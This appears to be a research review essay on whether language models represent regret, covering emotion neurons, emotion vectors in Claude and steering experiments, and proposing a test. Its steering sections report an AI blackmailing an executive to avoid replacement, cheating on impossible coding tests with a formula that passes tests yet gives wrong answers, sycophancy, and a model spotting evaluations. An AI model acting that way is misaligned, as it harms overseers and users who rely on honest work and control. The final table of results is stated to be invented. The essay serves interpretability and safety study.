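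These percentages seem too high for the definition. Suppose the data contain nine equally common categories, and a neuron responds most to sadness, surprise and anger, in no fixed order. A sad text then always scores above the six other categories, and above surprise and anger half the time:

AUROC = (6 + 2 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.875

No arrangement puts all three above that value, so a neuron can pass 0.9 for at most two of the nine categories. Even if unusually low activation also counted, the limit would be four of nine, or an average of 44% across the categories. Reichman and colleagues report an average of 75% for the six basic emotions and 88% for envy, excitement and neutral text. Either the categories were very unequal in size, or the score doesn't measure what the paper describes.

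They trained a small module to shift hidden states within 40 dimensions of the emotional space so that the model would name a chosen emotion. In English, this raised Llama's rate of naming that emotion from 9% to 83%. The 40 dimensions are clearly enough to control the label, but each one can involve every unit in a layer, so this result doesn't locate the code either.

The similarity of the directions across layers and datasets is therefore the better evidence for a distributed code. This is compatible with the circuit study, because even if relatively few neurons write information about emotion to the residual stream, the stream passes it to later layers, so emotion could be readable almost everywhere.

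### Why a direction need not be a set of neurons

A network can store more concepts than it has coordinates by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. Here is an example with three emotions in only two coordinates:

- Regret: (1, 0)
- Anger: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Joy: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one emotion is present, it is easy to identify, because the projection onto its own direction is 1 and the projections onto the others are about −0.5. But the first coordinate changes with all three emotions, and neither coordinate is specific to regret. Emotions can also interfere with each other when they occur together. Anger and joy, for example, add up to (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of regret. With 4,096 coordinates, there can be much less interference, since the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or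 0.016.

Superposition may affect the residual stream more than the feed-forward (multilayer perceptron, or MLP) neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, single neurons are a reasonable place to look for a concept, but single coordinates of the hidden state, which Cui and colleagues called neurons, are not.

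Redundancy is a separate obstacle, and it probably also explains the overwriting results for Llama 2. *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of switching off candidate neurons depended on the layers and on the proportion switched off. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that setting the "emotion neurons" in Llama-3.1-8B to zero made the model better at recognising five of the six basic emotions, by up to 7.9 percentage points for anger, and worse only at recognising surprise.

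Zheng and colleagues suspect that other neurons compensate, but the way they selected neurons may also be at fault. They chose the 1% with the lowest entropy. Low entropy should mean that a neuron fires mostly for one emotion, but their printed formula doesn't rescale each neuron's firing rates to add up to 1. As a result, a neuron that fires on 1% of tokens for every emotion has an entropy of 0.28, while one that fires on half of the angry tokens and 1% of the tokens for each other emotion has an entropy of 0.58 and looks less selective. Unless their code differs from the formula, the method favours neurons that rarely fire.

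Zheng and colleagues then developed an "adaptive" method, which weakens a different and larger set of neurons, and accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points for every emotion. But the method increased the strength of the intervention if accuracy on the development data didn't fall. Weakening almost any large set of neurons strongly enough would probably lower accuracy, and they don't report a control that weakened random neurons with the same tuning. Accuracy also fell on a second emotion dataset, which is some evidence that the neurons matter beyond the original texts.

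### The return to neurons in 2026

For several years, many researchers considered single neurons too confusing to study. Ryzhenkov and Volkov give the example of one that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A popular alternative was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a larger number of features, few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged the need for autoencoders in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which shows that descriptions of a model's computation in terms of feed-forward neurons are just as sparse.

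*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) answers three common objections to using neurons for interpretability. Working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" when it fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

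Their third finding, the most relevant to emotion, is that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Regret might similarly have no neuron of its own, only an interpretable group of neurons for mistakes, alternatives and apologies, which a researcher who looked only for a single neuron would miss.

The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled training examples, using descriptions of what makes them fire and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, their outputs worked about as well as vectors from trained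 methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Regret would be worth searching for in the same way, since this wouldn't require a dataset in which every positive example contains the word "regret".

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more general support from experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, and short written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

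Their figure for sparsity may not be typical. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same amount. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So a single word in an apology may depend on thousands of neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

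### When "regret neurons" would be justified

Four properties would justify the name, and researchers would have to establish them for a fixed set of neurons chosen in advance.

Candidate regret neurons should respond more to regret than to guilt, disappointment or simple correction, even in texts that don't contain the word "regret". Their effects should also be selective. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) has a good design for testing this. The researchers switched off the neurons for one emotion and measured how well the model recognized every emotion in speech. Recognition of the matching emotion suffered most, and the average effect on the others was much smaller. A similar test for regret should also switch off neurons that respond to reward or to any bad outcome, for comparison.

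*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, limited probes for various concepts to k neurons and varied k. Researchers could use the same method to find out how many neurons are needed to detect regret. If a probe worked well on new texts with k = 1 or k = 5, those neurons would be good candidates for regret neurons, but if it needed 2,000, it would make more sense to describe regret as a direction in activation space.

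To test whether the neurons are necessary for regret, researchers would set them to their average activation. The model should then express less regret in situations that normally elicit it, while its grammar, knowledge and other emotions remain intact. The researchers would have to judge the model's text rather than a probe or projection, and compare the effect with that of switching off random neurons with similar activity. The test is demanding because other neurons may encode the same information. A failure would rule out the claim that regret depends on these neurons, though they could still contribute to it.

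If the neurons are sufficient for regret, strengthening them should produce it where the model would otherwise show none, including regret expressed in words other than "I regret". Success would still not show what the neurons normally do. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on its strength, and found two vectors that each worked for their own task but steered towards an unrelated one when added together. Because an intervention at an unnatural strength can have effects that are weak evidence of the model's ordinary computation, the neurons should be tested at activations that occur in real text.

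**Stability.** The same neurons should pass these tests on stories, conversations and staged corrections written by different people or models. Neurons with the same role will be in different positions in another model, so researchers would have to repeat the search there and check whether it finds a group with the same effects. If a group worked only for the staged corrections, "neurons for apologising after a correction" would be a more accurate name.

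## Whose emotion is represented, and for how long

Even if a direction or a group of neurons passed every test for regret, researchers would not know from its activity alone whose regret it represents. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' transcripts, a user asks Claude for a monologue by a fictional AI that has developed its own goals. The "guilty" vector is active throughout, most strongly where the character admits to "strategizing around" its purpose. The guilt is the character's, even though Claude writes the monologue. In another transcript, the "sad" vector is active when Claude writes "I'm sorry you're going through a rough time" to an unhappy user. An active "regretful" vector could likewise reflect the user's regret, a character's regret, or just the apologetic words the model is about to write.

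### From the user's message to the reply

To separate the user's emotion from the Assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one they expected in Claude's reply. In one, the user has had chest pains for weeks but is sure it's nothing. In another, the user complains that Claude's last response was useless. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the last full stop in the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant", and over the first 20 tokens of Claude's reply.

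Values at the colon correlated with values in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for values at the user's full stop. The hidden state at the colon therefore contains much of the reply's emotional tone before Claude has written anything. The value for the "loving" vector rose at the colon for all eight messages, including the complaint, which Claude answered with "You're right to call that out".

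Eight messages are a small sample, and the colon has an advantage because it is right next to the reply. The researchers also report a correlation of only 0.11 between the readings at the full stop and the colon. This figure probably comes from a different selection of vectors, because if all three correlations were calculated from the same data, the two readings together would predict the reply's tone almost perfectly.

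The colon before the Assistant's reply is a sensible place to look for the Assistant's regret, but a high regret value there might only mean that an apology is coming. A model that had learned to apologise out of politeness would presumably produce a high value too.

### Context, negation and other people

The activation of an emotion vector depends on the layer as well as the token. In one test, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party in the same words. In early layers, the "happy" vector's activation differs between the two versions at "hard" and "good" but hardly differs during the description of the party. In late layers, the difference persists through the shared words and is large at the colon.

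Claude also resolves negation only in its later layers, so an early-layer reading of "I don't regret my answer" could easily look like regret.

When a word such as "her" refers to one of the two people in a scenario, only later layers represent that person's emotion at that word. Since the word itself doesn't indicate the emotion, the model must have retrieved it from the earlier text. But that text stated both people's emotions outright, so the model may have retrieved an emotion word rather than inferred how the person felt.

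Hollowell found possible evidence of the same process in Gemma 2 27B. For 36 of the 171 vectors, the highest activation in a large collection of documents was on the digit in a placeholder for someone's name, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". In that example the digit comes before "overjoyed", so the activation can't be a response to that word. The model may collect information about a person at their name, but Hollowell cautions that the peaks could be an artefact of the placeholders.

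### Present speaker and other speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for emotion representations specific to the Assistant. They had Claude write dialogues between a human and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker, such as an excited human and a melancholy AI. They derived four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion they averaged over and whose turn they read.

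| | Read on the human's turns | Read on the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two sets of present-speaker vectors were very similar, and so were the two sets of other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. The model seems to use one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the person they are talking to, much as "I" and "you" refer to different people depending on who is speaking. The philosophy paper *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls these representations "relationally indexed".

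Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar vectors. This is the main evidence that Claude has no emotion representation reserved for the Assistant, though the researchers can't rule out that their methods missed one. If there is none, the same "regretful" direction represents regret in the Assistant, the user and a character in a novel, and only the position in the text indicates whose regret it is.

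Even on the Assistant's own turn, the position can mislead, because the other-speaker vectors partly overlap with the present speaker's likely reaction. These are the present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry":

| Present-speaker vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.355 |
| Guilty | 0.338 |
| Docile | 0.332 |
| Regretful | 0.305 |

If a hidden state contained 10 units of "the other speaker is angry" and nothing else, its projection onto "regretful" would be 10 × 0.305 = 3.05, even though nobody in the conversation regretted anything. When the researchers added the "angry" other-speaker vector while Claude was replying to "Hi, Claude.", Claude wrote "I apologize for the inconvenience".

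This matters for any study that elicits regret by correcting a model, since a user who points out a mistake may sound annoyed. Researchers could check for the overlap by giving the same correction once in an angry tone and once in a cheerful one. The overlap may also come partly from the dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a plausible pair, such as an angry human and an apologetic AI.

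The way a speaker talks could also affect the readings. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* describes 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, written in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, all the versions shared one sentiment direction. But removing it typically left 83% to 91% of the length of the difference vector between the good and bad versions. Much of the remainder probably reflects details of individual events, but some of it varied consistently with tone and audience.

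A "regretful" vector derived from stories may therefore respond differently to a chatbot's polite regret. In Claude, the story-based and present-speaker vectors agreed fairly well on messages that imply an emotion (average R² of 0.66), but much less well for "calm" and "loving".

### The search for a lasting state

The story-based vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, so Sofroniew and colleagues call them "locally scoped". By contrast, someone who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

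They tried to find a state that lasts through everything a speaker says by training a probe for the speaker's underlying emotion, but the probe apparently overfit its training dialogues. Each dialogue began with a preamble that described the emotion, and the speaker then behaved in one of five ways.

| What the speaker does | Probe accuracy (chance: 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | 71.3% |
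| Hides it behind a different one | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Oddly, the probe did better when speakers hid their emotion than when they showed it, possibly because the model that wrote these dialogues left subtle traces of the underlying emotion in the wording. The neutral conversations are a better test because the researchers used existing conversations and generated only the preambles. Accuracy was much lower there but still almost six times chance, so some information from the preamble reaches later tokens. That information could just be a trace of the emotion word, which the preambles were supposed to state explicitly.

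The probe's highest-scoring passages in natural documents lacked emotion, but this is only weak evidence that it failed, because a probe for lasting sadness should detect a sad person even when they are discussing train times. Its very weak activations on these documents are stronger evidence of failure.

Hollowell applied a similar check to the ordinary story-based vectors in Gemma. All 171 were more active on their own stories than on natural text, by a median of 2.08 standard deviations. This is an easier test, since the vectors came from those stories, but it shows that emotion vectors don't always activate weakly.

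If Claude does maintain a lasting state, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that it is either nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values that attention uses. The model computes a key for each token, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which contains the information they retrieve. Information about a mistake could remain in these keys and values and enter the current hidden state only when it becomes relevant, so a probe that reads only hidden states could easily miss it.

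### Deflected emotion

In the same investigation, the researchers also made vectors from dialogues in which a speaker felt one emotion and displayed another. They used 100 dialogues for each of 210 pairs of emotions and averaged the hidden states by the emotion that the speaker was hiding. The resulting vectors were most active where the context implied an emotion that the speaker denied or avoided showing, as in "I am not angry", although the researchers had expected them to represent a hidden inner state. The vectors had little similarity to the story-based vectors for the same emotions.

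Claude replied calmly when users insulted it or told it that its advice had ruined their project. The "anger deflection" vector was active during these replies, but the ordinary "angry" vector was not. The steering results don't support the conclusion that Claude was secretly angry. Adding a deflection vector typically made characters deny their emotion, and it had little effect on blackmail. The vectors were also active on some very positive messages, which the researchers can't explain.

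A similar vector for regret might be active when a model calmly accepts a correction. It would indicate that the situation calls for regret the reply doesn't express, not that the model silently regrets its answer.

### Whether regret has to last

If a signal lasts for only a short stretch of text, that seems to count against its being regret. People can regret a decision for years, and Gilovich and Medvec's work on inaction suggests that some regrets become more prominent with time. A signal that appears during an apology and disappears by the next sentence looks more like part of the apology than a state that caused it.

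Persistence may be the wrong test for a transformer, the type of network behind these models. Brains need ongoing activity to maintain a state, whereas a transformer can use attention to look up earlier tokens when they become relevant. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that an Assistant's consistent emotional tone may come from reactivating similar concepts at each step. They leave open whether this difference from humans matters, practically or philosophically.

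The comparison with people is also complicated because people can regret something without constantly thinking about it. Someone who regrets selling a house may not think about it for weeks, until they drive past. We would still say that they regretted it all along, because the regret returns when something brings it to mind. Attention could give a model something similar within one conversation by letting it look up an earlier mistake, but the model would have to actually do this on later occasions when nobody mentions the mistake. No one has yet shown this for regret.

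Researchers could test this by correcting a model's mistake, asking several unrelated questions, and then asking one that invites the same kind of mistake. They could measure the "regretful" vector's activation just before the last answer and compare it with the activation in a conversation that contained no mistake. They could then repeat the measurement while blocking attention to the correction. If the vector was active without the block but inactive with it, the model had probably been recalling the correction.

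The Llama 2 study can't be used to answer this question, because its later prompts only describe the earlier mistake. *Functional Emotion Without Character* interprets even the stronger evidence from Claude as evidence of emotion concepts, not of "complete artificial emotions".

### What post-training changed

Emotion representations probably form largely during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns this base model into an Assistant and could make regret more or less active. To look for such changes, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and final versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used neutral questions and emotionally charged ones, such as how Claude feels about Anthropic possibly retiring it, and measured the cosine similarity between each emotion vector and the hidden state at the colon.

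The final model had higher values for "brooding" and "gloomy" and lower ones for "exuberant" and "playful". The shifts were much the same for neutral and charged questions, with a correlation of 0.90, so post-training seems to have changed the Assistant's general tone. The appendix lists all 171 emotions, including those closest to regret. (The changes may differ slightly from the other two columns because of rounding.)

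| Emotion | Base model | Final model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.0136 | 0.0267 | +0.0403 |
| Gloomy | 0.0023 | 0.0329 | +0.0307 |
| Sorry | 0.0063 | 0.0175 | +0.0113 |
| Regretful | −0.0016 | −0.0012 | +0.0004 |
| Remorseful | 0.0069 | 0.0063 | −0.0006 |
| Ashamed | 0.0048 | 0.0030 | −0.0018 |
| Guilty | 0.0014 | −0.0006 | −0.0019 |
| Self-critical | 0.0043 | 0.0006 | −0.0037 |
| Exuberant | 0.0088 | −0.0189 | −0.0277 |

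"Regretful" hardly changed, ranking 88th of 171 emotions sorted by change, so the gloomier tone doesn't amount to more regret. "Sorry" is the exception among the related words, but it can express sympathy as well as regret. These figures are averages over all the questions, so they could hide an increase that occurs only after a mistake. The examples the researchers discuss concern praise, loneliness and retirement. Comparing the two versions on conversations in which a user corrects an error would be more informative.

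The comparison also assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions. Hollowell points out that the researchers didn't measure this, and presents his results from a base model as the missing evidence. Those results show that a base model can have a similar arrangement of emotions. But he studied only the base version of Gemma, so they can't show whether post-training moves the "regretful" direction. Deriving the vectors separately from the base and final versions of the same open model would show whether it does.

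## Changing the representation to test its effect on behaviour

Readings alone can't show whether the "regretful" vector affects what a model does. Cui and colleagues altered only saved hidden states, and the circuit experiments on Llama and Qwen measured only the tone of replies. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured changes in its preferences, blackmail, cheating and flattery. Their results are good evidence that some emotion vectors influence behaviour, but the effects they describe are for emotions such as desperation and calm, not regret.

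### Strength, layers and tokens

To steer Claude, the researchers added a multiple of an emotion vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + s · N · v

Here h is the hidden state, v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, and N is the average length (norm) of the hidden states at that layer over a large set of texts. The strength s is therefore measured as a fraction of that average length.

Suppose N is 100 and a hidden state's projection onto v is 3. A strength of 0.05 raises the projection to 8, and a strength of 0.5 raises it to 53. If v were instead at right angles to the hidden state, a strength of 0.05 would rotate the state by about 3 degrees, and a strength of 0.5 by about 27.

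The steering strength matters because a large push can put the model in a state that no text would produce. When the researchers measured the "blissful" vector on descriptions of 64 activities, the values ranged from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are cosine similarities, like most of their other readings, a strength of 0.05 is roughly as large as that whole range, and a strength of 0.5 is almost nine times as large. Steering at several layers also has a cumulative effect, because the residual stream carries forward what was added at earlier layers. Results at 0.05 are therefore easier to trust than results at 0.5, though even a strength of 0.05 may push the model further than text normally does.

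The experiment tests different things depending on which tokens the vector is added to. Adding it to the description of an activity tests its effect on how the model evaluates that activity, while adding it as the Assistant writes tests its effect on how the Assistant acts.

If changing the representation along a direction alters behaviour as expected, this shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses it this way or that its label is right. The tokens that the "desperate" vector promotes most include "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate", so someone who had labelled it "urgency" would have predicted many of the same results.

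### Preferences

The 64 activities ranged from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone commit fraud. The researchers asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs, and compared the scores of the tokens "A" and "B". They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Openly admitting uncertainty or possible error had the highest rating, 2,885. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, being corrected after a mistake 1,833, formatting data into tables 1,374, and defrauding elderly people 583.

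Activities with a higher reading on the "blissful" vector tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those with a higher reading on the "hostile" vector tended to get lower ones (−0.74). Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, also found a correlation between emotion vectors and preferences in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether emotion vectors influence preferences, the researchers used them to steer the model's middle layers, at a strength of 0.5, as it read the descriptions of half the activities. They left the other half unsteered. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that was evenly matched with another would then win about 77% of their comparisons with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors,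 the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted preferences before steering. Random disruption of the hidden states would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

The strength of the steering complicates this result, though. The researchers also asked Claude to describe the activities while steered. At 0.3, steering with "blissful" led Claude to describe defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, Claude left out the fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from a failure to process the options correctly. The researchers acknowledge that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of its input.

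They also repeated the experiment at other layers with "blissful" and "hostile". The readings predicted preferences about equally well at every depth, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

Most of the preference effect seems to come from valence. The more pleasant Claude rated an emotion, the more strongly its vector tended to predict preferences, with a correlation of 0.76. If steering with "regretful" lowered the preference ratings, it would probably show only that regret is unpleasant.

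### Blackmail

In the blackmail test, the Assistant plays "Alex", an AI that handles email for a fictional company. It learns that a new AI system will soon replace it, that the chief technology officer is in charge of the transition, and that he is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version so often recognised the scenario as a test that it did not blackmail anyone.

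They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task asked for a function that sums a list of numbers, but Python's built-in method took about five times as long as the tests allowed. These are the results for the blackmail scenario and the list task at a steering strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
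| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Against "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The strongest part of this evidence is that adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects. If steering merely damaged the model, both would probably shift the results the same way. But the results for "calm" and "desperate" don't independently confirm each other. The "calm" vector lowers the score of the token "desperate", so the two vectors probably point in partly opposite directions.

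There is also some evidence that the "desperate" vector affects behaviour without steering. The researchers wrote six versions of a blackmail prompt and ran each 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" ones, even at the colon before the Assistant's response. Together with the steering results, this makes it more plausible that the model normally uses the vector. The evidence would be stronger if removing only the natural rise in "desperate" also removed the extra blackmail.

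Other emotions had less tidy effects:

- Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate.
- Steering towards "angry" raised it up to a strength of about 0.025, after which it fell.
- Steering against "nervous" raised it.

Valence can't explain this pattern. Happiness and sadness have opposite valence, but both lowered the blackmail rate. Desperation raised it, even though desperation is unpleasant like sadness. Intensity doesn't explain the pattern either, since desperation and nervousness are both fairly intense, yet adding desperation and subtracting nervousness both increased blackmail. The effect must depend on something more specific, such as the kind of action the emotion usually leads to.

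The fall at high levels of anger also shows that a lower blackmail rate doesn't always mean better behaviour. At a strength of 0.1, Alex emailed the whole company about the affair instead of scheming quietly. This didn't count as blackmail because Alex no longer had a secret to threaten anyone with. Strong steering against "calm" often had the same result.

The nervousness result may be the most relevant to regret. In the unsteered transcripts, Alex usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead. When nervousness was suppressed, it confidently argued that blackmail was justified. An unpleasant emotion can apparently restrain behaviour, and regret might do the same. But regret might also make the Assistant more desperate to repair the damage, and these results don't show which is more likely.

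All the reported results for this test used emotion vectors, so we don't know how a random vector of the same length would affect blackmail. This matters most for "happy" and "sad". Blackmail requires a plan with several steps, which almost any disturbance might disrupt. Steering could also affect blackmail by changing whether the model suspects it is being tested, since that suspicion was enough to prevent blackmail in the final version.

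### Cheating without emotional language

Across seven programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. For "calm", it fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range. The pattern was fairly consistent across the tasks.

In one steered attempt at the list task, Claude noticed that most of the test lists increased in equal steps, so a formula could give their sum. Its function checked ten elements and, if they fitted the pattern, applied the formula to the whole list, which could have 100,000 elements. The function passed the tests but would give a wrong answer, with no warning, for a list that broke the pattern outside those ten elements.

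Steering towards "desperate" produced that attempt, and its wording was as calm as in an unsteered one. Steering against "calm" had the same effect on behaviour but a very different effect on the text. Claude used a similar trick, and it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT" and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

### Giving in to criticism

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This test comes closest to a situation where a chatbot might express regret, because the Assistant receives feedback on an earlier response and can either stand by it or give in.

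Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering against them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the idea. With "loving" at 0.1, it called the paintings "a profound gift". With "calm" at −0.1, it swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

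Steering with the unpleasant emotions "desperate", "angry" and "afraid" had mixed effects on Claude's sycophancy that depended on the steering strength, so the effect of regret is hard to predict. A regretful Assistant might check the criticism more carefully, or it might accept any complaint. An experiment that includes only valid corrections couldn't distinguish these two responses, since both would look like an improvement.

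### Joy, anger and broken text

Choi and Weber steered LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct using the weights of a joy-versus-anger classifier as the steering direction. They added it to every token at three of the 80 layers, chosen because the classifier's accuracy rose most there. The prompt was just "Write one sentence." Three people who didn't know how each sentence had been produced rated 80 sentences, 20 for each of four conditions, on scales from 1 to 10.

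| Steering | Valence | Coherence | Recognisable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.88 | 8.68 | 100% |
| Joy, by way of neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 | 99% |
| Anger | 1.07 | 2.47 | 46% |
| Anger, by way of neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 | 53% |

Joy steering produced pleasant and mostly fluent sentences. With anger steering, fewer than half of the words were recognisable, and about 40% of those were swear words. Choi and Weber also tried steering through neutral, which follows the V shape of their emotion map more closely, in the hope of keeping the text coherent. This produced slightly more real words, but the raters found the sentences no more coherent.

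They conclude that the direction is "causally efficacious", which is true in that adding it changed the output a great deal. But the raters judged how unpleasant the sentences were, not how angry, and garbled obscenities would score low on valence whatever produced them. The four conditions also don't include unsteered sentences or a random direction. LLaMA may write fairly pleasant sentences without steering, so it is unclear how much of the 7.88 is due to steering.

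The strength was 1 in absolute units, so we can't compare it with the strengths used on Claude without knowing the length of LLaMA's hidden states at those layers. The collapse is still a useful warning, because a vector that damages a model could make it abandon its earlier answers more often. Experimenters could mistake this for regret unless they also check the model's fluency and its accuracy on unrelated questions.

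### Asking the model what it felt

Injecting a vector for regret and asking the model what it feels would be an unreliable substitute for behavioural tests, because the vector raises the probability of words about regret. If it is active during the answer, the model may write "I feel regret" without having detected anything about its own state.

Kalfus (November 2026) tried to avoid this in the experiment reported in *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*. Kalfus gave two open models, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6, a 975-word argument that language models can't feel emotion, and both gave answers that agreed with it. In another version, Kalfus fine-tuned Qwen on 1,200 of its own answers, generated with the argument in its prompt, but left the argument out of the training text. The controls were a model that was never given the argument and a copy of Qwen fine-tuned in the same way on the claim that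 it can't count letters.

Each model then received an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works. Kalfus injected an emotion vector, a control vector or nothing while the model processed a prewritten answer to that question. The injection stopped before the model was asked whether it had felt anything.

The design is clever, but it doesn't fully separate the report from the injection. Attention can still carry altered information from the doorknob answer to later tokens, so the emotion could affect the final answer without any self-monitoring. Each model also agreed to the argument in only one fixed reply. Kalfus writes that the experiment "perhaps" shows internal effects of emotional introspection, and adds that it is no evidence for or against consciousness.

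In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) took earlier tests of whether models can detect injected concepts and repeated them on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. A model's report of regret under steering would therefore be weak evidence of a regret state.

### What is known about steering guilt and regret

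Sofroniew and colleagues steered with the "guilty" vector, but their examples come from short prompts. They asked Claude "How does he feel?" and steered at strength 0.5 as the answer began. Claude wrote that the man felt "ashamed and guilty". When the question was "How do you feel?", the same vector had far less effect on the text, and Claude wrote that it felt "attentive and ready to help". When asked "What just happened?", Claude said it didn't know, so the vector didn't insert events from the stories used to derive it.

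Steering with a different "guilty" vector, derived from the present speaker's emotion in dialogues, made Claude confess to a user who had written only "Hi, Claude." In slightly broken English, Claude said that it had disclosed information about its training and should have told the user earlier. No such disclosure had occurred in the conversation, so a steered apology isn't evidence that the model has recognised an error.

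A limited search of 2026 papers found no experiment that steered a model with a "regretful", "remorseful" or "guilty" vector and then measured whether it corrected its errors, apologised or became more careful. Such an experiment may exist, for example in a developer's system card (the report that accompanies a new model). The preference test may have included "regretful" among its 35 vectors, but it didn't measure any of these behaviours.

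*From Apology to Action* (2026) provides some evidence on apologies and later actions from games in which language-model agents could apologise and pay compensation. In two of its example exchanges, an agent built on a Mistral model wrote, "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation." It then transferred nothing to the other agent in one exchange and 3 in the other. The agents' situations in the previous round differed, so the difference in payment may have been reasonable, but the sentence alone didn't indicate which agent would pay. The study didn't alter any hidden states, and it states that its experiments don't establish whether agents experience remorse.

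### An experiment for regret

The missing experiment wouldn't be especially difficult with an open chat model. Researchers could derive a "regretful" vector from stories that don't name the emotion, then proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model factual questions and keep its own answers, some right and some wrong.
2. Follow each answer with a user message that disputes it and gives a reason. The dispute is valid when the answer was wrong and mistaken when it was right.
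3. Steer while the model processes this message and writes its reply.
4. Stop steering, ask several new questions, and give the model a search tool for checking its answers.

The first outcome to measure is how often the model corrects wrong answers, compared with how often it abandons right ones. The second is apology, rated by people who don't know which vector was used and who count apologies even if they don't contain the word "regret". The third is later caution, measured by how often the model checks its new answers and whether those answers are more accurate. Accuracy is included because the vector might only trigger a habit of checking.

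The researchers should compare "regretful" with at least three kinds of control vector, all at the same strength. Several random vectors would show what any disturbance of that size does. "Sorry" would show whether the effect is only politeness or a readiness to apologise. A generic negative vector, the average over unpleasant emotions other than regret and its close relatives, would show whether any unpleasant emotion has the same effect. These invented results show how the controls could help:

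| Vector | Corrects wrong answers | Abandons right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Random | 58% | 12% | 46 points |
| "Sorry" | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Generic negative | 70% | 22% | 48 points |
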